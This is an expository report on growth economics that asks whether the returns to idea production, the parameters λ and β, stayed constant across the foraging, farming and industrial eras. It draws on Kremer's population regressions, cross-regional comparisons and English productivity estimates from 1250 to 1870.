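# Are the returns to idea production constant across economic eras?

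## What are the returns to idea production, and what would count as a change in them?

Economists who study long-run growth treat new ideas, such as better seeds, tools and methods, as something people produce through effort. The returns to idea production describe whether, and by how much, the effort needed for the next proportional improvement rises as knowledge accumulates. Most models represent these returns with a single exponent. Economists have estimated it mainly from twentieth-century records and then used it to reason about other periods, which is valid only if the exponent is the same in those periods.

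Ideas matter so much in growth theory because they are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022) gives the example that a million workers need a million computers, but a programmer has to write a spreadsheet only once for all of them. Income per person therefore depends on the whole stock of ideas, whatever the size of the population, and more people looking for ideas can make everybody richer.

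### The equation, term by term

The idea production function links new ideas to the effort spent on finding them and to what people already know:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the technology level, meaning the stock of useful ideas. Nobody can count ideas, so researchers use a proxy such as crop yield, the number of transistors on a chip or, most often, total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output left over after they account for measured labour, capital and land. R is research input. For prehistory, researchers may have to measure it by the whole population; for the modern United States, they usually divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers.

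The left-hand side is a proportional rate, so an "idea" here means, by convention, a percentage improvement. The convention matters enough that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) admit a more accurate title for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* would in some ways have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The coefficient δ (delta) is the efficiency of research at a given input and technology level. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how growth changes when more people do research at the same time, so that doubling R multiplies growth by 2^λ. Twice the researchers produce twice the growth if λ is 1, but less than that if λ is below 1, because they partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Michael Kremer's 1993 model of world population uses ψ for the same exponent and allows values above 1, because people in a larger network may help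 each other.

The remaining parameter is β (beta). At a given research input, doubling the technology level divides the growth rate by 2^β. Many papers instead write the equation for the absolute flow of new technology, δ × R^λ × A^φ. Dividing this by A gives the growth rate, so β = 1 − φ. Using φ makes it easier to distinguish two cases. If φ is between 0 and 1 (β between 0 and 1), old discoveries help today's researchers, but not enough to sustain proportional growth at constant effort. If φ is negative (β above 1), old discoveries make even the next absolute increment harder to get. People say "ideas are getting harder to find" about both cases.

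### Why β is probably above zero

The growth models of the early 1990s, following Paul Romer, set β at zero and λ at 1. Growth is then proportional to the number of researchers, and a permanent research subsidy raises growth permanently. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of the industrial countries contradicts this scale effect. American income per person grew at a nearly constant rate, 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994, according to Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s by the count of Bloom and colleagues, so with β at zero and λ at 1, growth should have risen 23-fold as well. Even at λ = 0.5, growth should have risen almost fivefold, and a λ close enough to zero to fit the record would mean that the amount of research hardly affects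 growth.

A better reply is that an economy makes more kinds of product as it grows, so research per product may have stayed flat even as total research rose sharply, and β could still be zero for each product. Only detailed records can settle this. For the aggregate, though, Jones's argument is hard to rebut. Economists call models with β above zero semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run pace depends on how fast research input grows, and so ultimately on population growth.

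### Steady growth, and what it conceals

Taking logarithms of the equation and differentiating over time, with δ fixed, gives

rate of change of the growth rate = λ × (growth of R) − β × (growth of A)

where the left-hand side is itself proportional. If growth is steady, the left-hand side is zero, and

growth of A = (λ/β) × (growth of R) = r × (growth of R)

The ratio r is the returns to research. If research input grows by 2% a year and r is 0.5, technology grows by 1% a year. When technology grows faster than that, the β term outweighs the λ term and growth slows. When it grows more slowly, growth picks up. r is also the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If λ is 1 and the starting stock is small, A^β is proportional to cumulative research, so doubling cumulative research multiplies A by 2^(1/β).

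The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research input. On a steady path, the data can identify only this ratio, not λ and β separately. Suppose research input quadruples while technology doubles and growth holds steady. With λ = 1 and β = 2, the extra research multiplies growth by four and the higher technology level divides it by four. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, both factors are two. Both pairs of values fit every point on the path equally well.

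Real data come close to this case. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a correlation of 0.974 between log American research input and log TFP. At that correlation, 67 yearly observations distinguish λ from β only about as well as three independent ones would.

Disturbances are more informative, because β governs how fast growth returns to its steady rate. In his 2022 review, Jones considers an economy that is growing at 2% but has a steady rate of 1%. Covering half the distance takes 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and 203 years if β is 0.2. An economy with a low β can therefore spend centuries away from its steady path, and dividing growth rates during that time gives the wrong r. Growth can also be smooth before an economy reaches its steady path. On Jones's rough accounting, population growth supplied only about 0.3 percentage points of America's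 2% annual growth in income per person since 1950. Most of the rest came from lengthening schooling, a rising share of people in research and improving allocation of talent, none of which can continue for ever.

### Falling research productivity with a constant β

Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by research input. It can fall while β stays constant, though such a fall is easily mistaken for a change in β. Suppose λ is 1, β is 2, and technology doubles. The term A^(−β) drops to a quarter of its old value, so holding growth at 1% a year takes four times the research input, and research productivity falls to a quarter of its original level. After a second doubling it is a sixteenth of that level, with β still at 2.

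If λ is 1, research productivity falls each year by β times the growth rate of technology, so it may fall quickly only because technology is improving quickly. In the standard example, computer chips, research productivity fell faster than in the American economy as a whole, even though Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 0.2 for chips and above 3 for the economy.

If β is constant and λ is 1, a plot of research productivity against the technology level, both on logarithmic scales, is a straight line with slope −β. A real change in returns would be a change in β, which bends the line, whereas a change in δ shifts it up or down without changing its slope. If λ is below 1, research productivity also falls as research effort grows, so a bend might come from either a change in β or the size of the research effort.

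### Changes in δ, in λ and in β

The table starts from the same economy, with λ = 1, β = 2 and research input growing by 2% a year, so that technology grows by 1%. It shows what happens after a single lasting change. The effect of changing an exponent depends on the units, since R^λ varies with whether one counts researchers singly or in thousands. The table therefore sets both R and A to 1 at the moment of the change, so that a new exponent affects only what comes afterwards. The last column applies Jones's formula for the speed of adjustment.

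| Change | Growth at once | Growth in the long run | Years to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ doubles | 2% | 1% | 20 |
| λ falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% | 41 |
| β rises from 2 to 4 | 1% | 0.5% | 20 |
| Research input grows by 1% instead of 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 41 |

An increase in δ (the printing press might be an example, or the research laboratory) causes a burst of growth that fades. Technology ends up about 41% above the path it would otherwise have followed, but the long-run growth rate returns to what it was. Economists call this a level effect. A change in the exponents has no visible effect at first, but it permanently changes the growth rate.

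The second and fourth rows are identical because only the product of λ and the growth of R enters the equation for how growth changes. A fall in λ therefore has the same effect on growth as a slowdown in true research effort that the statistics have missed. A historian who finds that growth has shifted between two periods has to rule out several other explanations before attributing the shift to a change in β.

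### When technology raises research input

So far we have assumed that research input grows at a rate set outside the model. For most of history it probably did not, because better technology fed more people, and more people found more ideas. Suppose that R is proportional to A^η, where η (eta) measures the strength of this feedback. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λη − β). Growth therefore speeds up as technology advances if λη is greater than β, which is equivalent to η × r being greater than 1. With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and η = 1, the growth rate doubles every time technology rises fourfold. This happens without any change in the parameters, and while ideas are still getting harder to find in the sense that β is above zero.

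*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) analyses the case η = 1, with population as the historical feedback and AI systems that do research as a possible future one. (Ord writes r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is not the r used here.) It also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, although the usual power-law equations suggest otherwise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is more general. It adds up the strength of every route by which existing technology affects the flow of new technology, and growth accelerates when the total exceeds 1. It lets λ and β vary, so an acceleration can begin and later die out. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar condition for a whole economy, where higher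 output also funds more research.

A model with fixed exponents can even produce slumps. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), a large stock of knowledge can make new ideas so hard to produce that innovation collapses. Knowledge then shrinks, innovation becomes easy again, and the economy overshoots. A historical acceleration, plateau or slump is therefore weak evidence about β unless we know how research input was changing at the time.

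### Four eras and four answers

The foraging era runs from the origin of our species to the first farms, roughly 12,000 years ago, and the main large-scale evidence of its technology is how many people wild food supported. The farming era lasted from then until the late eighteenth century, mostly in what economists call a Malthusian economy, where better technology raised population and left income per person roughly unchanged. In the industrial era, from the late eighteenth century to the early twentieth, income per person began a lasting rise, while craftsmen, engineers and part-time inventors did most of the inventing. In the modern era, from about the 1930s, firms, universities and governments employ professional researchers, and statisticians record the number of researchers and the growth of productivity.

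On one view, β is the same in all four eras because it is a property of the ideas themselves. Some useful discoveries are harder than others, people tend to make the easy ones early, and β summarises how quickly the rest get harder. Growth would then have differed between eras because populations and feedbacks differed. This view is simple, but β already varies widely between modern fields, with Jones citing values from 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. A constant β would therefore have to hold for some broad aggregate or for each field separately.

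Others would attribute much of the variation to measurement. If one analyst measures technology by A and another by A², the second will find half the β and twice the r from the same history. Measures of research input are just as uncertain. Erdil and colleagues point out that a count of chess-program researchers could include only the people working on the leading engines or everybody working on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow far faster. TFP is itself an estimate, and for China after 1978 they cite one source's figure of 3.6% annual growth and another's of near zero.

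β may instead depend on researchers and their institutions. People must learn more and more before they reach the frontier of a field, which economists call the burden of knowledge, and established firms may spend more of their research budgets on defending their market position. If these factors account for most of β, it should change when training or incentives change, or when the researchers are no longer human.

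The last answer is that β differs from era to era because the available ideas differ. Something similar happens within single fields. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in two series on cancer treatment rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. Of the four answers, this one needs the most evidence. A different r in the farming and modern eras would not establish it, because λ might have changed instead. Establishing it requires separate estimates of β from at least two eras, with technology measured in the same units in both.

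## What do foraging and farming populations say about the returns?

For the foraging era and most of the farming era, we have only rough population estimates, because nobody measured productivity or counted inventors. In a Malthusian economy these may be enough, because population reflects both how many people might have had an idea and how good their technology was at feeding them. On this basis, Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* draws conclusions about idea production from population estimates that go back a million years.

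### From population to β

Kremer assumes that output depends on technology, people and a fixed amount of land. Each extra person therefore adds less than the one before, and

income per person = A × p^(−s)

where p is population and s is land's share of output. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of s, since landlords in sharecropping usually take less than half the crop and even very poor economies do some work other than farming.

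In Malthus's model, population grows when income per person is above some customary level and shrinks when it is below, so income always returns to that level. A × p^(−s) is then constant, which makes A proportional to p^s. If s is one third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people, so we can infer from a 3% rise in population that technology has improved by about 1%.

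Now take the idea production function, use the whole population as research input, and replace A with p^s. The result is

growth rate of p = constant × p^(λ − s × β)

The exponent λ − sβ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the growth rate rises when population is 1% larger. If λ is 1 and β is zero, doubling the population doubles the growth rate. If λ is still 1 but β is 1 and s is one third, the elasticity is two thirds, and doubling the population raises the growth rate by 59%. If β is 3 instead, the elasticity is zero, and a larger population does not raise the growth rate.

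One elasticity cannot determine both λ and β. Kremer gives an extreme example in which population has no effect on ideas (λ = 0) but β is −3, so that every advance speeds up the next. Population growth would still be proportional to population in this case. He rules it out with modern evidence, because technology doubled after the Second World War, which should have raised its growth rate eightfold if β were −3. He also uses modern growth rates to solve for both exponents.

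A small land share, s, also makes β hard to estimate precisely. Since β = (λ − elasticity)/s, an error of 0.1 in the elasticity becomes an error of 0.3 in β when s is one third. When s is one tenth, a value Kremer considers for an economy that also uses capital, the error in β is 1.

### What the regressions test

Kremer took his population figures for years before 10,000 BC from Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates, and his figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). He regressed the population growth rate on population size across 37 intervals between 1,000,000 BC and 1990. Annual growth was 0.524 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.026. The intercept was indistinguishable from zero, as his simplest model predicts, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in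 growth. When he gave long intervals more weight, the coefficient was 0.504 and the share of variation explained fell to 62%.

Kremer then let the exponent on population vary instead of fixing it at 1. The estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the sample ended in 1960 or 1980. He warns against relying on them, since a wide range of values fits almost equally well. If the exponent is about 1 and β is not negative, λ must be about 1 or more.

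This is good evidence that population growth has risen with population over the very long run, but much weaker evidence about foragers and the first farmers. The regression minimises absolute errors, and ancient growth rates are all close to zero. Around 1000 BC, with 50 million people alive, the fitted line gives growth of about 0.02% a year, while the table has 0.14%. The line is too low by a factor of about six, but the gap is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so it hardly affects the fit.

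Results from other population series confirm that the early figures matter little. Deevey estimates 86.5 million people in 4000 BC, while McEvedy and Jones estimate 7 million. When Kremer ran the regression on Deevey's series alone, the coefficient was 0.522, almost unchanged despite the twelvefold difference. The coefficient therefore provides little evidence about 4000 BC.

Kremer has evidence that the relation is older than industry. When he lengthened the sample one period at a time, population became a significant predictor by 4000 BC, though in the unweighted regressions it lost significance for a time after the second century. In his long-run averages, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then to AD 1, and by 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. But to tell whether β was the same in each era, we need the elasticity within each one, not a comparison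 between them.

### The elasticity within each era

The table below is calculated from Kremer's figures and does not appear in his paper. Each row divides the change in the log of the growth rate by the change in the log of population between the first and last intervals of a span. The last column assumes that λ is 1 and the land share is one third.

| Span, by the start of each interval | Rise in population | Rise in growth rate | Elasticity | β |
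|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 1,000,000 to 25,000 BC | 27-fold | 10-fold | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| The same, using mid-interval populations | 12-fold | 10-fold | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| The same, with McEvedy and Jones's total for 10,000 BC | 27-fold | 4-fold | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| Farming, 5000 BC to AD 1700 | 122-fold | 10-fold | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| Farming, 5000 BC to AD 1 | 34-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| Farming, 8000 BC to AD 1650, Deevey's series | 102-fold | 4-fold | 0.31 | 2.1 |

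The most direct comparison is between an elasticity of about 0.7 for foragers and about 0.5 for farmers. Taken at face value, these figures imply that β rose from 0.9 to 1.6, so each advance slowed further progress more in the farming era than before it. However, the two elasticities would be the same if β stayed at 0.9 and λ fell from 1 to about 0.76. A difference in land shares could also explain them, but only if land's share was about 0.18 among foragers and a third among farmers. It seems more likely that foragers had the higher share, since they depend more directly on what the land provides.

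The other foraging rows show that the estimate of β depends heavily on which population figure is paired with each growth rate. Each growth rate in the table is an average over a whole interval, and the first interval lasted 700,000 years, during which population rose eightfold. Pairing that average with the population at the start is arbitrary. If the geometric midpoint is used instead, β is close to zero.

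The choice of source matters just as much. Kremer used Deevey's population figures for both 25,000 and 10,000 BC, which is sensible because switching sources between the two dates would distort the growth rate. But if the population in 10,000 BC was 4 million, as McEvedy and Jones estimate, growth was 0.0012% a year rather than 0.0031%, and the foraging β is 1.7, slightly above the main farming estimate. These estimates rest on only three growth rates. The elasticity is 0.19 between the earliest two and 1.6 between the later two.

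For farming populations, the elasticity depends on the end date. Population rose 34-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1, but the growth rate rose only from 0.034% to 0.056%, so the elasticity falls to 0.14 if we end at AD 1. We can't end at AD 200, 1200 or 1600, because growth in the intervals that follow is exactly zero, and zero has no logarithm. Averaging growth over longer periods avoids that problem but makes the elasticity even smaller. Population grew by 0.071% a year from 5000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.075% a year from AD 1 to 1700, although it was typically about eleven times as large in the second period. These averages give a β of nearly 3.

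This is partly because the later period included the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the fall of the Ming dynasty. Such disasters lower population growth regardless of how hard ideas are to find. The farming β could therefore be anywhere from about 1.6 to nearly 3, and the foraging β anywhere from 0.2 to 1.7. These ranges are compatible with a rise in β, but they don't rule out a single value for both.

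### The jump at the start of farming

The largest change came between the two eras. Population grew by 0.0045% a year in the interval starting in 10,000 BC and by 0.034% a year in the one starting in 5000 BC. Growth was more than seven times as fast, although the population had risen only from 4 million to 5 million. If both points lay on one curve, the elasticity of growth with respect to population would be 9. With λ at 1, that requires a β of −24.

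The jump also explains why the elasticity is higher for the whole period from 1,000,000 BC to AD 1700 (0.83) than for foraging (0.71) or farming (0.48) alone. About a third of the acceleration over that period, on a log scale, came between the intervals starting in 25,000 BC and 5000 BC, when population grew by only half.

A change in δ fits this pattern better than a change in an exponent because it can raise growth immediately, even if the population barely changes. For δ to explain the pattern, settled life would have had to make each person six or seven times as likely to find and pass on something useful. Kremer does suggest, when discussing the Americas, that agriculture may have been a group of related inventions, each making the others easier. In this report's terms, that is a period of low β that ends when people have found most of those inventions.

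Another possibility is that neither δ nor the exponents changed. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) treats the adoption of farming as one large rise in A followed by a long series of smaller ones. Farming took millennia to spread, and populations took time to fill the land it opened up. Some of the growth after 5000 BC would then be the delayed effect of an old idea, whereas Kremer's simple model attributes all of it to new ideas. Ashraf and Galor also found that the advantage of an early start faded. A territory whose people had farmed for 1% longer was 3.5% more densely populated in AD 1, 2.9% in 1000 and 2.1% in 1500.

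Errors in the population estimates could also explain part of the jump. The growth rate after 5000 BC depends on a rise from 5 million people to 7 million over a thousand years. If there were 6 million people in 4000 BC instead of 7 million, growth rose only fourfold. In Deevey's series, by contrast, population grew by 0.07% a year from 8000 to 4000 BC and then by only 0.011% a year until AD 1. We would expect this pattern if farming was a single large rise in A. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, growth stays high after the jump, which makes a lasting rise in δ more plausible.

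### Where the population figures come from

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, compared the main long-run population series and found most of them close together, except around 5000 BC, when one estimate is about eight times the others. He adds that this agreement doesn't make the estimates correct.

The population figures for foragers rest on very little direct observation. Dow and Reed (2008) explain in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* that scholars such as Deevey took the area that people had settled by a given date and multiplied it by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. The estimate then rises whenever people enter a new continent. Some of those migrations needed new technology, such as boats or warm clothing, but others needed only a change in climate. The foraging elasticity may therefore describe the settlement of the continents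 and have little to do with the pace of invention.

Dow and Reed argue that evidence of technological progress has to come from rising population density within a fixed region with fixed resources. They review studies of western Europe, Peru, Australia and Tasmania, among other places, and find populations that stayed level for millennia or rose and fell with the climate. They conclude that population growth before farming was typically centred on zero. That may be too strong, because at the rate in Kremer's table for 300,000 to 25,000 BC, a population would grow by only about 4% in ten thousand years, which archaeologists probably could not detect. The regional evidence is compatible with a very slow upward trend but cannot be used to measure one.

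Dow and Reed also propose a different account of how foragers innovate. They represent the technique for obtaining each food as a string of ones and zeros, with one best string. Children copy their elders with occasional errors and keep an altered copy only if it works better. As a technique approaches the best string, fewer errors can improve it, and eventually progress stops. Progress resumes when the climate changes, because a larger population or a failing food supply makes foragers try foods they had ignored, for which easy improvements remain. On this account no constant β describes the foraging era, because returns fall to zero for each food and recover only when foragers turn to a new one.

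Foragers also changed biologically. Kremer's series begins with *Homo erectus* because that species made tools. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, points out that brain volume has since grown from around 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres, and models a population whose capacity to innovate evolves as the population grows. If that happened, δ was rising throughout the foraging era. That rise would explain part of the acceleration, so the true elasticity would be lower than 0.71 and β higher than 0.9.

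Historical records improve the later figures less than one might hope. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones made their population estimates. They worked backwards from the earliest census, gave the same growth rate to countries they thought similar, and inferred populations from the kind of economy they believed a place had. For 35% of the countries in their atlas, population exactly doubles between AD 1 and 1000. They preferred their world total for AD 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected.

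Kremer anticipated this last problem. He argued that if McEvedy and Jones filled gaps with steady exponential growth, they made growth look independent of population, which biases the data against his model. That is a fair defence for his purpose, which was only to show that growth rises with population, but it doesn't help in estimating β. Smoothing pushes the elasticity towards zero, which pushes the estimate of β towards 3 if λ is 1 and the land share is one third. The low elasticity between 5000 BC and AD 1 may be partly due to the smoothing.

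Even the growth rates for a well-documented country can be badly wrong. For England and Wales from 1650 to 1700, McEvedy and Jones's figures imply growth of 0.26% a year, but a later reconstruction from counts of births and deaths, cited by Guinnane, shows a decline of 0.07% a year. Errors in different countries may partly cancel in a world total. But the elasticity depends on growth rates, and modest errors in two population levels can produce a very large error in the growth rate between them.

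### Did better technology raise population but not income?

Kremer's second step assumes that every improvement in technology raised population and left income per person unchanged. Ashraf and Galor note that he does not test this assumption. If technology also raised income per person, A grew by more than the population figures imply.

They tested the assumption by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If it holds, places with better technology should have had more people per square kilometre but the same income per person. Their main stand-in for technology was the number of years since most people in a territory took up farming. Places that took up farming early might have had some other, unmeasured advantage, so for population density they also ran the test using only the differences in timing that they could trace to the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication.

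Ashraf and Galor had income figures for 31 countries in 1500. Countries that had farmed for 1% longer had, on average, 1.34% more people per square kilometre and 0.16% more income per person, though the income difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Countries with 1% more productive land had 0.58% more people per square kilometre and 0.04% more income per person. The results for the two earlier years are similar.

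With so few countries, an income effect of 0.4% would be within the margin of error, so the test can't rule out some response in income. It does suggest that density responded much more than income, which is roughly what Kremer's method requires. But the density figures again come from McEvedy and Jones. If they assumed that places with long-established farming had dense populations, the result partly reflects that assumption.

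Guinnane also found that many of the country figures in the density data are only shares of a regional total, including three quarters of those for the Americas. When he removed them, Ashraf and Galor's main effect remained significant, but its size changed greatly.

### Do more people find more ideas?

All the values of β in the table assume that λ is 1. World totals can't test that assumption because they provide no separate populations to compare, so Kremer looked for populations that had lost contact with each other. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. These regions started with similar technology, so if people are the source of ideas, the regions with the most land, and hence the most people, should have made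 the most technological progress.

By 1500, the Old World was the most technologically advanced, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, and then Tasmania, which lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. Flinders Island has about 680 square kilometres of land, and its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if size made no difference, the four regions with surviving populations would fall into this order one time in 24, and all five would do so one time in 120.

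He also predicted each region's population density. He assumed that every region started with the same density, set λ to 1 and β to zero, and chose the remaining constant to match the Old World.

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km², around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by choice) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
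| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are close, but the one for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. The constant Kremer needed is also about six times the one from his regressions. He credits the economist David Romer with observing that a λ below 1 and a negative β would fit the Americas better, although modern data rule out a negative β.

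The ordering is the strongest evidence here that λ is above zero, but it isn't enough to estimate λ. There are only five regions, and they differed in more than population. For instance, a larger landmass is likely to contain more species worth domesticating, which would help its people advance faster even if extra people contributed nothing.

Anthropologists have looked for the same effect by counting tools. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that Tasmanians lost skills they once had over about 8,000 years, probably including how to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets and fishing spears. His explanation is that most learners end up slightly worse than the person they copy and only a few end up better, so a small group may have too few of these better learners to make up for what the rest lose. The idea production function has no term for forgetting, so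 if he is right, it doesn't apply to very small populations.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that islands in Oceania with more people had more kinds of fishing tools and more complicated ones. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* extended the test to 40 small-scale groups that produce their own food. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of kinds of tool a group had and 39% of the variation in the tools' total number of parts. Measures of the risk of food shortage did not add significantly to the explanation.

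The results for foragers are much less favourable to the population hypothesis. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a comparison of North American hunter-gatherers from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, in which groups facing greater environmental risk had richer toolkits. According to a tally quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, more than two thirds of all tests of the hypothesis have failed to support it. Critics conclude that population size is a poor explanation for the changes archaeologists see.

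The Tasmanian case is disputed. According to a review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanians did stop making simple bone tools, but they were making more complex things, including canoes and clothes. The paper also reports an experiment in which successive participants made paper aeroplanes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distances improved only among those who saw the work of one, perhaps because more examples overloaded people's memories. An experiment with paper aeroplanes is limited evidence about ten thousand years of toolmaking, but it does show that access to more people's ideas needn't lead to better ones.

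Even the favourable toolkit studies don't settle the value of λ. In a Malthusian economy, better tools feed more people, so larger groups would have better tools even if λ were zero. The estimate of β depends heavily on λ. If λ among foragers were 0.5 rather than 1, an elasticity of 0.71 would imply a β of about −0.6, meaning that each advance made the next one easier.

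## What changed around the Industrial Revolution?

England has records of both wages and population from the middle of the thirteenth century, so we can see what happened to income instead of assuming that better technology left it unchanged. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses these records to estimate English productivity for each decade from 1250 to 1870. It finds no growth before about 1600, growth of about 2% a decade for the next two centuries, and about 5% a decade after 1810, which is still only about half a per cent a year.

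### English productivity from 1250 to 1870

The method starts from Kremer's relation between income, technology and population, with wages in place of income per person. In logarithms,

log wage = constant + log A − s × log population

where s measures how strongly crowding on the land lowers wages. Once we know s, we can treat any change in wages that population does not explain as a change in A.

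Bouscasse and colleagues estimated s using the Black Death, which killed people for reasons unrelated to wages or technology. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s, when a new law was meant to hold wages at their old level. The comparison gives an s of 0.70, so a 10% fall in population raises wages by about 8%.

The main result can be seen in wages and population without statistical analysis. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown over that period, wages would have been higher in 1630. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which in this model requires higher productivity.

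Growth most likely began in 1600. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that it began before 1640 is 60%, and the probability that it began before 1680 is 73%. Bouscasse and colleagues fixed the date of the later acceleration at 1810 in advance rather than estimating it. In a 2023 draft, they instead reported growth of 3% a decade up to 1760 and 6% from 1770.

The size of the acceleration depends heavily on how they treat land and capital:

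| Version of the model | Growth per decade, 1250–1600 | 1600–1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, and land becomes less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version because of coal. Animals, people and firewood all need land to supply energy, but a steam engine needs very little. Coal supplied half the energy used in England and Wales in 1700 and 92% in 1850. They estimate that s fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860. With a lower s, extra workers and machines added more output than before, so less of the growth is attributed to productivity. They accept that one could equally count this change as productivity growth. That may suit this report better, since the steam engine was itself an idea.

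The productivity measure used by Bouscasse and colleagues also includes the effects of much besides technology, such as institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation. They find that English productivity was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500, whereas Gregory Clark's series puts it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. They trace part of the difference to an error in an earlier version of Clark's series.

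These estimates also affect what we can infer from earlier populations. The calculations of β from Kremer's data used a value of one third for s. If s was 0.54, the main foraging estimate falls from 0.9 to about 0.5 and the main farming estimate from 1.6 to about 1, although other populations may not have resembled the English. Population also responded slowly to income. After a plague, it took between 116 and 354 years to recover half the loss, depending on whether the model allows for changes in the number of days people worked, so population is a reasonable guide to technology over millennia but a poor one from one century to the next.

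### What the dates can tell us

England had about the same population and productivity in 1630 as in 1300, but productivity stagnated after 1300 and grew after 1630. This is the most useful fact in the series because, in the idea production function, the same research input and technology level give the same growth rate unless a parameter has changed.

The plagues can't account for all of this difference. They reduced the number of people who might have had ideas by at most half. If λ is 1, half the people would have produced half the later growth, or about 1% a decade. Over three centuries, that would have raised productivity by about a third.

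Something other than the size of England's population must therefore have changed around 1600. People may have become better at finding ideas (a higher δ), more of them may have been looking, or more ideas may have arrived from abroad. A fall in β is a less likely cause, because it raises growth only as technology rises above the level at which β changed, and English technology had not yet risen.

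The dates also count against the theory that growth began with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power and may have made property more secure. Growth probably started earlier, although the simplest version leaves a 27% chance that it did not start before 1680. In that version, growth was 4.2% a decade from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810, so it did not accelerate much after the revolution. But many other changes happened at about the right time, including the spread of printing and literacy, the sale of monastery land, the arrival of skilled refugees and the expansion of Atlantic trade. We can't tell from the productivity series which of them mattered.

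The acceleration after 1810 is harder to interpret. In the preferred version, growth was 2.5 times as fast in 1835 as in 1705, the midpoints of the two periods, although technology was about 40% more advanced. This requires δ × R^λ to have risen 2.5-fold if β is zero, 3.5-fold if β is 1 and about sevenfold if β is 3. England's population grew roughly 2.5-fold over the same period. If λ is 1, population growth explains the whole acceleration when β is zero, but when β is 3, something else must have nearly tripled δ × R^λ.

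In the version with capital and a constant role for land, the required increases are about fivefold, elevenfold and 45-fold, so population growth isn't enough even if β is zero. Whether idea production changed during the Industrial Revolution therefore depends on the value of β and on how we account for coal. Even if we knew both, we couldn't tell from productivity figures alone whether people put more effort into research or got more from the same effort, because δ and R^λ enter the equation only as a product.

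### More effort spent on finding ideas

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, keeps δ, λ and β constant over 25,000 years and attributes the change to research input. In his model, inventors receive some fraction of output, and the same fraction of workers become inventors. This fraction represents patents, prizes, patronage and anything else that lets people profit from a discovery. He sets λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, so r is 1.5.

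The model produces thousands of years of very slow growth and then a rapid rise in income, even if this fraction stays at 0.5% throughout. This can happen if r is greater than land's share of output, which Jones sets at one third. Technology then improves fast enough to outweigh the crowding caused by a larger population. People also choose to have fewer children once they are richer. An industrial revolution can therefore happen without a change in any parameter, although such a change may affect when it happens.

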